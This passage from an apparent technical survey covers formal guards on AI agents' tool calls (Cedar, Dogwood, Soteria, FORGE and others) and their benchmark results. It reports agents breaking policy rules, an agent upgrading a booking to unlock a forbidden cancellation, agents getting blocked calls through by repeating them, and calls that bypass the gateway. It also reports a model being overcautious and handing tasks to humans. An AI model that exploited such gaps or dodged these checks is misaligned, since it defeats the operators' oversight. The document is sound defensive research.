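**A forbid that cancels a permit.** One policy permits refunds below $100 for Gold customers. Another forbids refunds below $500 for Gold and Platinum customers. To find out whether the permit has any effect, the solver looks for a request that satisfies:

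tier = Gold and refundAmount < 100
and not ((tier = Gold or tier = Platinum) and refundAmount < 500)

Any request that satisfies the first line has a Gold tier and an amount below $500, so it can't satisfy the second. The forbid therefore blocks every refund that the permit was supposed to allow. Each policy looks sensible alone, and the author may have typed "less than" for "more than" in the forbid.

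Adding a condition to an exception can make a policy allow more, even though the edit looks stricter. For example, a policy permits bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 items, unless the order contains a limited-edition product. Someone edits the exception so that it applies only if the order contains a limited-edition product and has more than 200 items. The policy now also permits discounts on orders of 50 to 200 items that contain a limited-edition product.

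Let *q* be the number of items and *L* mean that the order includes a limited edition. The two versions are:

old = q ≥ 50 and not L

new = q ≥ 50 and not (L and q > 200)

A request that satisfies "new and not old" is a limited-edition order of between 50 and 200 items, such as AWS's example of 73. No request satisfies "old and not new", because an order without limited editions passes both versions. Cedar Analysis therefore reports that the new policy is "more permissive" for discounts. It also reports that the unchanged refund rules are equivalent.

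This comparison saves a reviewer from working out the effect of the edit by hand. But it can't determine whether the change was a mistake, because the shop may have decided to discount small limited-edition orders.

AgentCore runs some of these checks automatically. When someone attaches policies to a gateway, Cedar Analysis examines the whole set for conflicts, redundant policies and other logical errors. If it finds any, AgentCore rejects the change and returns a description of the problem.

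A set of policies can pass these checks and still be wrong. Suppose the shop wants Gold customers to get refunds of up to $50. It keeps the permit for amounts below $100 and adds a forbid for amounts above $50, but whoever writes the forbid types "below" instead of "above". Gold customers can now get refunds of at least $50 and less than $100, but nothing smaller. The solver reports no error because both policies still have an effect, neither contradicts itself, and its input doesn't include what the shop intended.

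### Drafting policies from English

Many people who know a company's rules can't write Cedar, so AgentCore also accepts rules in plain English. A language model turns these rules into draft Cedar policies, and the service checks each draft in two stages.

Policy in AgentCore first generates a schema from the tools' MCP descriptions and validates the draft policy against it. If the model writes *refundTotal* but the tool's field is named *refundAmount*, the draft fails. Cedar Analysis then looks for policies that allow everything, deny everything or contain impossible conditions. Errors from either stage guide corrections to the draft. The process resembles the grammar check in Automated Reasoning checks, but here the solver also tests what the rules do.

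The second stage checks only for faults that would be suspicious in any company's policies, so it catches the Gold-and-Platinum mistake but would miss the reversed $50 limit.

Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, give a more realistic example of a mistake that generic checks would miss. At one company, finance managers may pay invoices only during business hours. Each invoice also needs approval, with an exception for managers on the corporate network, who can skip the approval but must still keep to the hours:

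intended = manager and business hours and (approved or corporate network)

A model might write the exception as a separate permit, which gives:

drafted = (manager and business hours and approved) or (manager and corporate network)

The draft is valid Cedar and reads naturally, but it lets a manager in the office issue an unapproved payment at midnight. Neither permit is redundant or impossible to satisfy. A solver could find the midnight payment immediately by comparing the draft with the intended rule, but if the company already had the intended rule in Cedar, it wouldn't need the draft.

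AWS has a newer tool for drafting policies in Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to an agent's earlier actions. *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* similarly warns that validation doesn't confirm that a policy matches what its author meant. The tool returns each policy next to the sentence it came from so that someone can compare them. Some sentences are ambiguous. For example, "No more than three transfers per hour" could mean three by each caller or three from each account, and a model has to pick one.

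The tool sets aside rules that Dogwood can't express. An instruction to act in the customer's best interest, for example, sets no condition on a tool call. Another rule bans wire transfers on weekends and bank holidays, but Dogwood can't determine the day of the week. Setting such rules aside is safer than letting a model approximate them, because an approximation might pass every check and still enforce the wrong rule.

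### How often the drafts are right

AWS says the feedback loop significantly improves accuracy but gives no measurements. The best available evidence comes from researchers at the Stevens Institute of Technology, who tested language models on the same task without AgentCore.

Zhou and colleagues gave models 375 sets of requirements in English, each with a schema, and judged the resulting policies against hidden checks for each set. A "ceiling" is a Cedar policy that defines the most a draft may allow, and a "floor" defines the least it must allow. The solver compares the draft with both.

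| Model | Valid Cedar | Passed every check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.9% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained on Cedar examples | 99.2% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, after further training with solver feedback | 99.2% | 46.9% |

The two leading models almost always wrote valid Cedar, but only about a third of their policies met the full requirements. Schema validation would therefore have caught very few of the errors. The small Qwen model did better after training, but it had an advantage because its test questions came from the same 44 subject areas as its training data.

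The trained Qwen model's success rate rose from 42.9% to 64% when it was shown which checks its policy had failed, often with a counterexample, and tried to repair the policy. Telling it only that the policy had failed added two percentage points. AWS's loop also returns specific errors, but this result doesn't show that it would gain as much, because the experiment's checks described the requirements for each task and AWS's checks are generic.

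*AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that creates such checks before anyone writes the policy. The system breaks the requirements into single conditions, and a person or a language model approves each one. It then combines the approved conditions into floors and ceilings. A model drafts a policy and revises it until the solver confirms that it satisfies these bounds.

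In 200 cases, each with a separately prepared correct policy, AutoCedar using GPT-6-Luna produced an equivalent policy 89% of the time. When GPT-6-Luna wrote the policy directly, the rate was 66%. That 66% is twice the rate of the larger models in the other study, so accuracy seems to depend heavily on how complicated the requirements are. Some of the failures in the other study may also come from faulty checks, because AutoCedar generated the checks.

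Nineteen of AutoCedar's policies passed all their checks but were wrong. In 17 of these, a floor required the policy to allow something that the correct policy denies. The solver correctly checked the policies against the approved conditions, but those conditions didn't match the requirements. Vatsa and colleagues haven't yet tested the approach with human reviewers, who might catch more of these errors or might approve conditions without reading them closely.

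The security company Sondera tried to catch such errors with a second language model. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) had one model draft Cedar policies from 88 rules for an agent that handles medical records. Cedar's tools checked the drafts for errors and conflicts, and another model judged whether they matched the original rules. The researchers then replayed recordings of agents at work to see what the policies would have blocked.

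On ordinary tasks, the policies blocked the agent in 253 of the 259 recordings where it tried to change a record. Mondl and colleagues present this as evidence that their policies cover more rules than an earlier set of handwritten checks, which implemented only 23 of the 88. But a policy that denied every change would have blocked the agent in all 259. Many of the agents may have broken the rules, for instance by not asking for confirmation before making a change. Measuring the policies' accuracy would also require testing them on changes that the rules allow.

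### Calls that bypass the gateway

AgentCore's policies apply only to tool calls that pass through the gateway. Cedar does not check refunds issued by a function in the agent's own code, or commands the agent runs on the computer that hosts it. The company therefore has to make sure the refund system accepts requests only from the gateway.

AWS has extended Cedar to local actions taken by scripts. Its *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution* describes Rex, which runs scripts in a language with no built-in access to the computer. A script can read a file or restart a service only through operations that Rex provides, and Rex checks each operation against a Cedar policy.

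Unlike Policy in AgentCore, the Open Agent Passport from APort Technologies runs inside the software that hosts the agent (Uchibeke, 2026, *Before the Tool Call*). It can therefore check local commands as well as remote tools, but it depends on the host software to call it every time. Its refund rules deny amounts above a limit, unsupported currencies and unlisted reason codes. As in AWS's examples, the model writes the reason code, so the rule can check that the code is listed but not that the reason is true.

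Uchibeke also sketches a proof that the same call always gets the same decision and that a missing policy leads to a denial. Like the properties AWS proved for Cedar, these are properties of the decision procedure, so they hold no matter how badly the rules are written.

*aiAuthZ* (2026) moves the check to a separate machine that also holds the passwords for the tools, so an attacker who takes over the agent's computer can't read the passwords or rewrite the policy.

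### Rules that depend on earlier calls

Cedar evaluates each request using only the data supplied for it, so it can miss a harmful sequence of calls that each look acceptable. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) gives the example of an agent that looks up a customer, invents a different account number and transfers money to it. The lookup is acceptable, and the transfer would be too if the account number were correct.

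With Cedar alone, the shop has to track earlier events elsewhere and pass the result in with each request. For example, it could put a customer's refund total in the signed token, but the total would be out of date as soon as the agent issued another refund.

AWS released Dogwood in August 2026 to handle such rules. The gateway records the calls and results in each session, and Dogwood policies can search, count or add them up. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) explains that Dogwood turns each condition about the past into an extra field, fills it in from the record, and lets Cedar decide. Cedar still receives the history as data, but the customer no longer has to supply it.

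This solves the problem with the *approved* field. In an example from AWS, a bank forbids refunds above $500 unless a supervisor approved that particular charge within the last 30 minutes. The model can ask for approval, but Dogwood looks for the answer in the recorded result of an earlier call to an approval tool, and the model can't write that result.

Small differences in wording can change which calls a policy allows. InfoQ describes a $5,000 limit on transfers and an agent that requests three transfers of $2,000 at the same time. A policy that adds up completed transfers allows all three, because none has completed yet, while one that adds up requested transfers blocks the third.

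A Dogwood condition can also look back at most 24 hours and only within one session, according to AWS's *Temporal policies*. The AWS customer's application defines what counts as a session. Each new session starts with an empty history, so a shopper who opens ten sessions could get ten times the refund limit. The shop therefore can't rely on Dogwood to enforce its $1,000 monthly cap on refunds.

The greatest drawback is the loss of formal analysis. InfoQ reports that Cedar's analysis tools don't work on policies with conditions about the past, which is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language. A company that adds such a condition can block the third transfer, but it can no longer use Cedar Analysis to prove that an edit hasn't made the same set of policies more permissive.

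## Soteria: checking an agent's plan before it acts

An airline might tell its agent to verify a customer's identity before changing a booking and to change each booking at most once. Enforcing these rules requires the trace, because a request to move booking B7 to Friday looks the same whether it is the first change or the second.

Temporal logic can express the rule in two formulas, in which *verify* and *change* stand for the two kinds of tool call:

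not ((not verify) until change)

always (change → not next eventually change)

"A until B" means that B happens at some step and that A holds at every step before it. The first formula therefore forbids a change with no verification before it, and the second forbids a change that comes after another change.

Suppose the agent verifies the customer, looks up the booking and moves it to Friday. This trace satisfies both formulas. If the customer then asks for Saturday and the agent changes the booking again, the first formula still holds because the verification came before both changes, but the second formula fails. Both formulas are safety properties, so a program that records the trace can block the second change.

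The formulas treat all bookings alike, however, so an agent that changed two different bookings once each would also break the second one. To avoid this, the rule has to refer to individual calls and their fields:

for all calls c and d that change a booking: if c comes before d, then c.booking ≠ d.booking

Dogwood, AWS's extension of Cedar, can also enforce rules that depend on earlier calls, but refusing a call may leave the agent stuck. If the agent moves B7 to Friday and then learns that the customer also wants business class, it has already used its only change. An agent that planned ahead could have made both changes in one call.

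*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built around such planning. A language model writes a plan, a verifier checks it against the rules before any tool runs, and a monitor then checks each tool call as the agent makes it.

### How the verifier checks a plan

Soteria's plans are guarded transition systems, which are flowcharts in a form that a program can analyze. Each step makes at most one tool call, and a branch can have a guard, a condition that must be true before the agent may take it. He and colleagues give the example of a customer who wants to cancel reservation RES123. In their simplified policy, the airline allows this only within 24 hours of booking and only if the customer hasn't yet flown any part of the trip. A model might write this plan:

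1. Look up the reservation.
2. Calculate how many hours have passed since the booking.
3. If the result is 24 or less, go to step 4. Otherwise, refuse and stop.
4. Cancel the reservation.

The plan omits the check for flown flights. The verifier detects this by following every path through the plan and keeping a log of the calls on it. When a path ends, its log must satisfy every rule, including this one:

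for every call c that cancels a reservation, there is an earlier call d that checks for flown flights, with d.reservation = c.reservation and d.result = true

On the path through step 4, the log contains a cancellation but no check for flights already flown, so the rule fails. Soteria identifies the failed rule for the model, which then revises the plan. The model gets up to eight retries.

The verifier also checks that the plan can't get stuck. The two guards in step 3 cover every possible number of hours. If the model had written "less than 24" and "more than 24", a booking made exactly 24 hours ago would fit neither branch, and the verifier would reject the plan.

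Dafny, a program verifier that uses the Z3 solver, carries out these checks. As in Cedar, a ban on loops keeps the checks manageable. Soteria also has a library of verified sub-plans for standard procedures such as cancellations and refunds, which the model can combine without writing out each procedure again.

Rules can restrict where a value comes from as well as the order of calls. In AWS's refund example, the model could write a false order date, but a Soteria rule could require the date to match the result of an earlier lookup of the same order. Soteria also has a weaker "value-flow" condition, which requires only that an earlier result contributed to a value. A plan that refunded double the price of a reservation would satisfy this condition, because the refund was calculated from the price. The 98 rules in Soteria's evaluation compare values directly instead of using value flow.

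### Why the proof depends on tool contracts

The verifier runs before any tool does, so the lookup's result isn't available yet. The verifier relies instead on a contract for each tool, with a precondition that the inputs must satisfy and a postcondition that the output is then expected to satisfy. A payment tool's contract might require a positive amount and a valid payment method, and specify that the tool returns a confirmation number.

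At each step, the verifier combines the postconditions of the earlier calls with the guards on the path, and must prove that these facts imply the next tool's precondition. It treats a sub-plan like a tool and uses only its contract. The verifier has already proved the sub-plan's contract, whereas a language model drafts the tools' contracts and people review them.

If a contract is wrong, Soteria can approve a harmful plan even when its proof is correct. Suppose the tool in step 2 returns days instead of hours. For a booking made ten days ago it returns 10, which is less than 24, so the agent cancels a reservation it should have kept. Soteria compares each tool's result with the tool's postcondition at run time and aborts if the result violates it. This helps only if the contract is specific enough, since one that required only "a number of at least zero" would accept the 10.

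### Keeping the agent to the rules

Verifying a plan doesn't force the agent to follow it. Soteria shows the agent the remaining steps and removes branches that no longer apply. For example, if the booking is 26 hours old, only the refusal remains. In the mode that He and colleagues tested, the agent can still choose a different call, which is useful if the customer also asks about another reservation. A stricter mode allows only the calls in the plan.

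The monitor adds each proposed call to the trace and tests whether the result would break a rule. It doesn't need a solver because it has the actual values. If the agent tries to cancel without checking for flown flights, the monitor blocks the call and identifies the missing step. The agent can then check and try again.

The monitor also covers cases where the model runs out of retries before producing a fully verified plan. Soteria then uses the best plan it has and warns the agent about the rules it couldn't verify.

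The monitor can't enforce liveness properties, which require something to happen eventually. For example, one rule in the tests requires an agent to read a file back after writing it. The verifier can ensure that the plan includes this step, but if the agent abandons the plan, the monitor can only report at the end that the step is missing. Soteria's guarantee therefore depends on the agent following the plan for rules like this one, though not for safety rules. The description by He and colleagues, that the guarantee holds whether or not the agent follows the plan, is true only of safety rules.

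### Zero violations on 207 tasks

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer. They also used 43 of the 108 tasks in Toolathlon, which take many steps and involve files, documents and a command line. They compared Soteria with an unguarded agent and three other guards. NeMo Guardrails has a language model judge each call, while AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts check calls against formal rules.

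The table shows percentages of tasks. Soteria's agents broke no rules, so the last column is also the share of all tasks they completed.

| Tasks and model | Broke a rule, no guard | Completed, no guard | Completed within the rules, no guard | Completed within the rules, best other guard | Completed within the rules, Soteria |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airline, GPT-5.4-mini | 36 | 48 | 34 | 50 | 60 |
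| Airline, Gemini 3 Flash | 42 | 52 | 28 | 36 | 62 |
| Airline, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 58 | 30 | 26 | 70 |
| Airline, Claude Opus 4.6 | 18 | 64 | 52 | 56 | 88 |
| Retail, GPT-5.4-mini | 14 | 27 | 20 | 19 | 35 |
| Retail, Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 38 | 34 | 39 | 46 |
| Retail, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11 | 39 | 32 | 30 | 56 |
| Retail, Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 54 | 46 | 39 | 90 |
| Toolathlon, GPT-5.4-mini | 58 | 12 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
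| Toolathlon, Gemini 3 Flash | 49 | 14 | 2 | 0 | 16 |
| Toolathlon, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44 | 16 | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| Toolathlon, Claude Opus 4.6 | 44 | 30 | 12 | 9 | 19 |

With the other guards, agents broke a rule in between 7% and 54% of tasks, depending on the model and benchmark.

Soteria's monitor enforces the same rules that He and colleagues used to count violations, so its zero violations show that the monitor works but are little evidence that the rules capture the airline's policy. In one airline task, an agent without the monitor upgraded a customer to business class, which made the reservation eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled it. The benchmark gave the agent full credit, although He and colleagues consider this a workaround that the policy doesn't permit. Soteria's monitor would have blocked the cancellation because the agent hadn't checked whether any of the flights had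 already been flown. But as published, the rules would allow the workaround if the agent made that check and looked up the reservation again after the upgrade.

The number of completed tasks is a fairer test, since the benchmarks measure it independently of Soteria's rules. By this measure, the airline and retail results are strong, especially for Opus. Without a guard, Opus was often too cautious on retail tasks. It made the required change in only 57% of the tasks that needed one, and in 23 tasks it handed the customer to a human. When it had a plan that specified the change, Opus always made the change. On Toolathlon, however, both Claude models completed fewer tasks with Soteria than without it.

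He and colleagues also added Soteria's parts one at a time on the airline tasks. GPT-5.4-mini broke rules 13 times with an unverified plan, 10 times with a verified one and 12 times with a verified plan that used sub-plans. Gemini's counts were 27, 24 and 22. Adding the monitor reduced both models' counts to zero, so it accounts for most of the improvement. They didn't test the monitor without a plan, which would have shown how much planning adds to it.

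Plans usually passed verification. With GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, 65 of 68 plans passed within the retry limit, compared with 38 of 60 when the model had to write everything without sub-plans.

Most of these results come from a single run. When He and colleagues repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini, they could allow only three retries per plan. Soteria completed 50.8% of tasks within the rules and AgentSpec completed 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. AgentSpec still averaged 4.4 violations per run.

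Soteria also costs more on airline tasks, because it writes a new plan each time the customer replies. The average cost rose from $0.03 to $0.13 with GPT-5.4-mini and from $0.32 to $0.80 with Opus. Toolathlon tasks need only one plan, and Soteria was cheaper on them with all four models. Opus's cost fell from $0.97 to $0.43, but it also completed fewer tasks.

### Mistakes in the rules

Writing the rules took a few hours per benchmark. A language model drafted them, and He and colleagues compared the drafts with the policy clause by clause. This produced 24 rules for the airline, 33 for retail and 41 for Toolathlon. When they audited the results, they still found that they had encoded some rules wrongly and missed others. They corrected these errors but didn't report how many they found. Because of the corrections, the final rules partly reflect the benchmark tasks.

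At least one published formula still looks too permissive. The policy offers compensation of $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. The formula accepts either amount without checking whether the flight was cancelled or delayed, so an agent could pay $100 per passenger for a delay.

*MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses a solver to find mistakes of this kind when building compliance tests. In its example, an employee orders a monitor that is in stock. The company's manual requires the agent to check the inventory and then assign a warehouse worker to fetch the monitor. A language model turns this into checks on the trace, such as "the agent assigns a worker after checking the inventory" and "the agent doesn't create a purchase order". Separately, the model describes what each tool requires and changes. For example, the agent can assign a worker only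 if the item is in stock.

The solver then looks for disagreements between the two versions. It first searches for a sequence of up to 16 calls that passes the checks but violates a tool's requirements. It also searches for sequences that the tools allow but fail exactly one check, which may mean the check is too strict. The language model uses each conflicting sequence to correct one of the versions, and the solver searches again.

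MANTRA encodes the first check by requiring an inventory check at some position and an assignment at some later position, so an agent that assigned a worker, checked the inventory and then assigned the worker again would pass.

MANTRA generated 703 candidate tests for six sets of procedures, and 285 of the tests passed both the solver's checks and a manual review. Anand and colleagues found no test among the 285 in which the model had made the same mistake in both versions. When they ran six language models on the tests, 76% of the failed checks involved a call the agent had skipped, and only 2% involved calls in the wrong order. In one retail task, the customer wanted to exchange an item in an order that could no longer be changed. One model looked up the relevant records and made no change, while two others looked up the order and immediately tried to change it.

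People may disagree about which formula is correct. *NEUROSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) examined four datasets that researchers use to test translation from English into temporal logic. In one example, a robot must go first to place A, then to place B and stay there. It isn't clear whether the robot may pass through B on its way to A. The dataset's formula allows this, but Saha and colleagues argue that whoever wrote the instruction probably included "first" to forbid it. They also found that in one dataset, 76 of the 100 test questions were exact copies of training examples.

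On one dataset, removing the ambiguous sentences raised the accuracy of a language model with a few worked examples in its prompt from 76.5% to 97.4%. Most of its apparent errors had therefore come from those sentences, on which a model could be marked wrong for a reasonable reading. The airline's rule about bookings is also ambiguous, since "at most once" could mean once per booking or once per conversation.

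NeuroSTAR, Saha and colleagues' translation system, uses language models to write several formulas for each rule. It then finds traces that some formulas allow and others don't, and has a language model judge which of them the English rule allows. Amazon's chatbot check also compares several translations, but NeuroSTAR uses the differences between its translations to improve them.

Real rules are much harder to translate than the datasets suggest. The sentences in one dataset averaged 9 words, and four translations of each sentence had the same meaning 87% of the time. For sections of Virginia's driving law, which averaged 273 words, this happened only 25% of the time. After NeuroSTAR refined its translations, Saha and colleagues generated one violation of each formula and asked people whether it broke the law. They judged that it did in 89 of 106 cases. This is a weak test, because a formula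 can be right about one violation and wrong about others.

### Four other designs

*Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents* (Winston, Winston and Just, 2026) uses the Z3 solver to check each tool call before the agent makes it. A language model extracts the facts from the conversation, and the solver determines whether the call could comply with the policy. If the facts don't settle whether it complies, the call goes ahead. Amazon's chatbot check is stricter, because it would label such a case Satisfiable instead of Valid.

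This makes gaps in the rules dangerous. When Winston and colleagues translated the airline policy with Amazon's Automated Reasoning tool, the translated rules allowed cancellations within 24 hours of booking but didn't forbid later ones. The solver therefore allowed late cancellations until the team corrected the rules by hand. On the 50 airline tasks, about half of the unguarded agent's write calls (calls that change data) were invalid. The solver reduced that share to 29%, but the agent also made fewer correct changes, so overall task success stayed about the same.

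In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) write rules in temporal logic and use them to score a trace, block calls or train a model. The score is the weighted share of rules that the trace satisfies. They tested seven models on artificial procedures with simple arithmetic tools. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 94% of answers right but scored 0.74 for following the procedure, so a model can get the right answer even when it skips steps or does them out of order.

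Using the score as a reward in training a small model with 4 billion parameters raised its accuracy from 13% to 57% and its average score from 0.56 to 0.78, and cut its average number of tool calls from about 50 to 9. The model also improved on kinds of procedure that it hadn't seen in training, though it never solved the one that combined nested loops with branches.

*PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) uses a second language model instead of formal proof. It turns a policy into a flowchart, and the second model tracks which step the conversation has reached. Each time the customer replies, the second model tells the agent which step comes next. With PolicyGuide, the share of tasks that a GPT-5.4 agent completed in all four attempts rose from 46% to 62% on airline tasks, from 60% to 61% on retail tasks and from 19% to 61% on telecom tasks.

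Telecom support often means diagnosing a fault, telling the customer what to do and checking whether it worked. The agent might not change anything itself, so a guard that checks only write calls has little to check. Kang and colleagues prove that such a guard can guarantee a correct procedure only if every possible first mistake is one of the calls it checks. An earlier guard of this type raised the telecom result only from 19% to 20%. Soteria's rules cover all tool calls, but they would still miss an instruction that the agent gives only in words.

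Giving the agent the flowchart alone wasn't enough. On a set of 40 retail tasks, the share of tasks the agent completed in all four attempts fell from 58% to 35% when it had the flowchart but no second model. PolicyGuide adds about $0.40 per conversation and offers no formal guarantee. Its model can misjudge a step, and an agent can get a blocked call through by immediately repeating it.

The simplest design, from *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026), uses four short pieces of ordinary code, called "gates", to compare a proposed change with the airline's database. The airline's tools accept forbidden changes without an error message, and 78% of the unguarded agent's failures left wrong data without one. With the gates, GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with three times as many runs showed almost the same gain.

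The gates varied widely in quality. The cancellation gate blocked 161 cancellations, all correctly, and produced most of the gain. Another gate blocked 42 baggage changes, 40 of which should have gone through. In one task, a customer lied to get a forbidden cancellation. Because the cancellation gate relies on the database, not the customer's story, agents with it handled this task correctly in all 16 attempts. Agents without it succeeded at most once in 16.

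### Does blocking lower task success?

Blocking a call can stop an agent from finishing a task. Soteria's evaluation allows 36 comparisons between an unguarded agent and one with a guard other than Soteria, counting completed tasks whether or not the agent broke a rule. The guarded agent completed fewer tasks in 26 comparisons, more in nine and the same number in one. Each result comes from a single run, and some differences are small, but the pattern suggests that these guards usually reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. With Soteria, which combines blocking with a plan, the agent completed more tasks than the unguarded agent in nine of 12 comparisons.

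The results with gates show that blocking can also help without a plan. τ²-bench scores an airline task mainly by the final state of the database, so an agent that makes a forbidden change usually fails. Blocking the change gives the agent another chance. The gain was largest on the tasks where a gate blocked something, and Reddy and colleagues found no clear change on the others. This is the cleanest evidence on the question, because only the gates differed between the two conditions and the result held up when repeated. But it covers only one set of tasks, and the main result is for a weak model. GPT-5.2 also improved, from 61.2% to 71.6%, but Reddy and colleagues didn't repeat that test.

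Retail tools already reject many forbidden changes, so gates add little there. In a small test on eight retail tasks, the success rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8% with gates, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the drop came from a bug that made one gate block corrected calls.

An agent's performance also depends on what happens after a call is blocked. In one airline task, the same gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which failed all five attempts. Elkoussy and Perez compared two responses to a violation. The first blocked the call with a warning but let the agent repeat it, and the second ended the run after three violations of the same rule. Warnings improved the compliance scores of five of the seven models and raised accuracy by about 2 percentage points on average. Ending the run gave three models their lowest scores because they had no chance to recover.

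Elkoussy and Perez's tools only did arithmetic, so stopping early was harmless. They warn that stopping a real transaction halfway can itself do damage, for instance if an agent has cancelled a customer's old flight and the guard then blocks the new booking. A guard that checks one call at a time catches this problem only after the cancellation. Soteria's verifier can catch it before either step runs, if the rules and contracts describe what would block the booking.

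## FORGE: tracking what an agent's actions depend on

Cook's bank wants a guarantee that its agents won't pass information between its consumer and investment wings. Suppose a service agent may read customers' accounts and write to a planning agent, and the planning agent may write to the investment wing. Each permission is reasonable, and a gateway that checks calls one at a time would approve every call. But if the service agent summarizes an account for the planning agent, which then mentions the account to the investment wing, the agents have broken the bank's rule. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that permissions control only whether an agent can access information, and that restricting how the information is used afterward requires a separate mechanism, information-flow control.

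A rule about the order of actions, like the ones Soteria checks, could forbid any message to the investment wing after any agent has read an account. In a busy bank, that rule would block nearly every message to the wing.

### Comparing runs that differ in one secret

The classic definition of "no information flows" is noninterference. It compares runs of the same system that start from different data:

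if two starting states look the same to the investment wing, then the results of running the system from them also look the same to the investment wing

Suppose two runs start from the same state, except that a customer named Dana has $900 in the first and $90,000 in the second. If the agents tell the investment wing to offer Dana a bond fund only in the second run, the message reveals something about her balance.

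A single trace can't show that noninterference holds. If an agent reads Dana's account and then recommends the bond fund, the trace may be harmless, because the agent may recommend that fund to everyone. Finding out would require comparing it with the run in which Dana had $900, which never happened. Noninterference is a hyperproperty, the computer science term for a property that compares several runs, whereas safety and liveness properties concern one run at a time. Two runs can be enough to refute noninterference, but matching pairs of runs don't prove it unless they cover every possible pair. Language models complicate the comparison because the same account may produce different messages by chance.

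Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, consider noninterference too restrictive for agents, because enforcing it would forbid almost any outwardly visible call once an agent might have read something confidential. They use a weaker property, explicit secrecy, which covers data that the system passes along directly but not what an observer could infer from the agent's choice of calls. For example, a program that sends "yes" whenever a balance exceeds $50,000 copies nothing from the account, but anyone who knows the program can tell from the message that the balance is above that amount.

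### A graph of possible dependencies

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, which checks whether an action could depend on a particular piece of data within a single run, instead of comparing runs. FORGE records every message, tool call and tool result as a node in a graph, and draws an edge from each event to any later event it may have influenced. A tool's result depends on the call that produced it, and a model's response depends on every message in the history it received. When several agents are working, their events may have no meaningful overall order, so the graph records only which events could have affected which.

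When an agent tries to act, FORGE holds the action until the graph includes everything that led up to it. It then combines the action's details, the authenticated identity behind it, and the relevant part of the graph. FORGE applies a policy to these facts, written in Datalog, the logic language that Rego builds on. As in Cedar, a denial overrides a permission, but the company chooses what happens if the policy yields neither. If FORGE blocks the action, it gives the agent the reason so that the agent can try something else.

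Three rules are enough for one direction of the bank's policy:

```
Consumer(e) :- AccountRecord(e).
Consumer(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Consumer(d).
Deny(a)     :- SendsToInvestment(a), Consumer(a).
```

The symbol ":-" means "if", and a comma means "and". An event counts as consumer information if it is an account record or depends on another event that counts as consumer information. FORGE denies any message to the investment wing if the message counts as consumer information. Information going the other way needs a matching set of rules.

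Now suppose that three agents produce these events:

| Event | What happens | Depends directly on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| e1 | The research agent receives public interest rates and shares them | Nothing relevant |
| e2 | The service agent receives Dana's account record | Nothing relevant |
| e3 | The service agent sends the planning agent a summary | e2 |
| e4 | The planning agent tries to message the investment wing | e1 and e3 |
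| e5 | The research agent tries to message the investment wing | e1 |

The first rule marks e2 as consumer information. The second rule then marks e3 because e3 depends on e2, and in the next round it marks e4 because e4 depends on e3. The third rule denies e4. Another round adds no new facts, so the evaluation stops. No rule has marked e5, so the research agent's message goes out if the bank has set the default to "allow". The planning agent never opened an account, so a check of only its own calls would have missed the problem.

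The evaluation always stops because Datalog rules can't create new values. With five events, there are at most five possible facts of the form Consumer(e) and five of the form Deny(a). Each round either adds a fact, without removing any, or ends the process. Rules may use "not", for example to deny a call that has no approval, but Datalog must work out all the approvals before it applies the "not". This excludes circular rules such as "deny an action if nothing denies it".

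FORGE also lets rules call outside functions, including a language model, and the argument for termination doesn't cover those calls. It doesn't cover comparing whole policies either. Recursive Datalog has the same limit as Rego here, so the bank couldn't always prove that an edit had left its policy's decisions unchanged.

Like AgentCore's gateway, FORGE can block only the actions that pass through it. The graph must also contain every relevant dependency. Some dependencies can be missing when a function launches several tasks at once, because FORGE may return a verdict before it has recorded all of the tasks' messages.

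### What the experiments measured

Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on three kinds of work. In the first, an agent running GPT-4.1-mini summarized documents from a classified file system and emailed the summaries. The agent without FORGE had a written instruction not to leak anything. In the second, five agents investigated drug side effects and needed approval before they queried a US government database of drug labels. The third was τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark that Soteria's evaluation also used. They ran it with three models and four attempts at each task.

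| Test | Violations, without → with FORGE | Tasks completed, without → with FORGE | Mean time, without → with FORGE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classified files | Leaks in 5 of 5 trials → 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 → 5 of 5 | 5.3 s → 7.6 to 11.1 s |
| Drug side effects | 40 unapproved queries in 15 trials → 0 | 15 of 15 → 15 of 15 | 59.4 s → 67.3 s |
| Airline service | Not counted | 74.7% → 81.5% | 67.1 s → 70.7 s |
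| Retail service | Not counted | 86.3% → 87.4% | 63.8 s → 63.6 s |

Only the first test involves confidential information, and it repeats a single scenario five times with a small model. It shows that the mechanism works, but gives little evidence of how often an agent would leak information in practice or how often FORGE would interfere with the agent's work.

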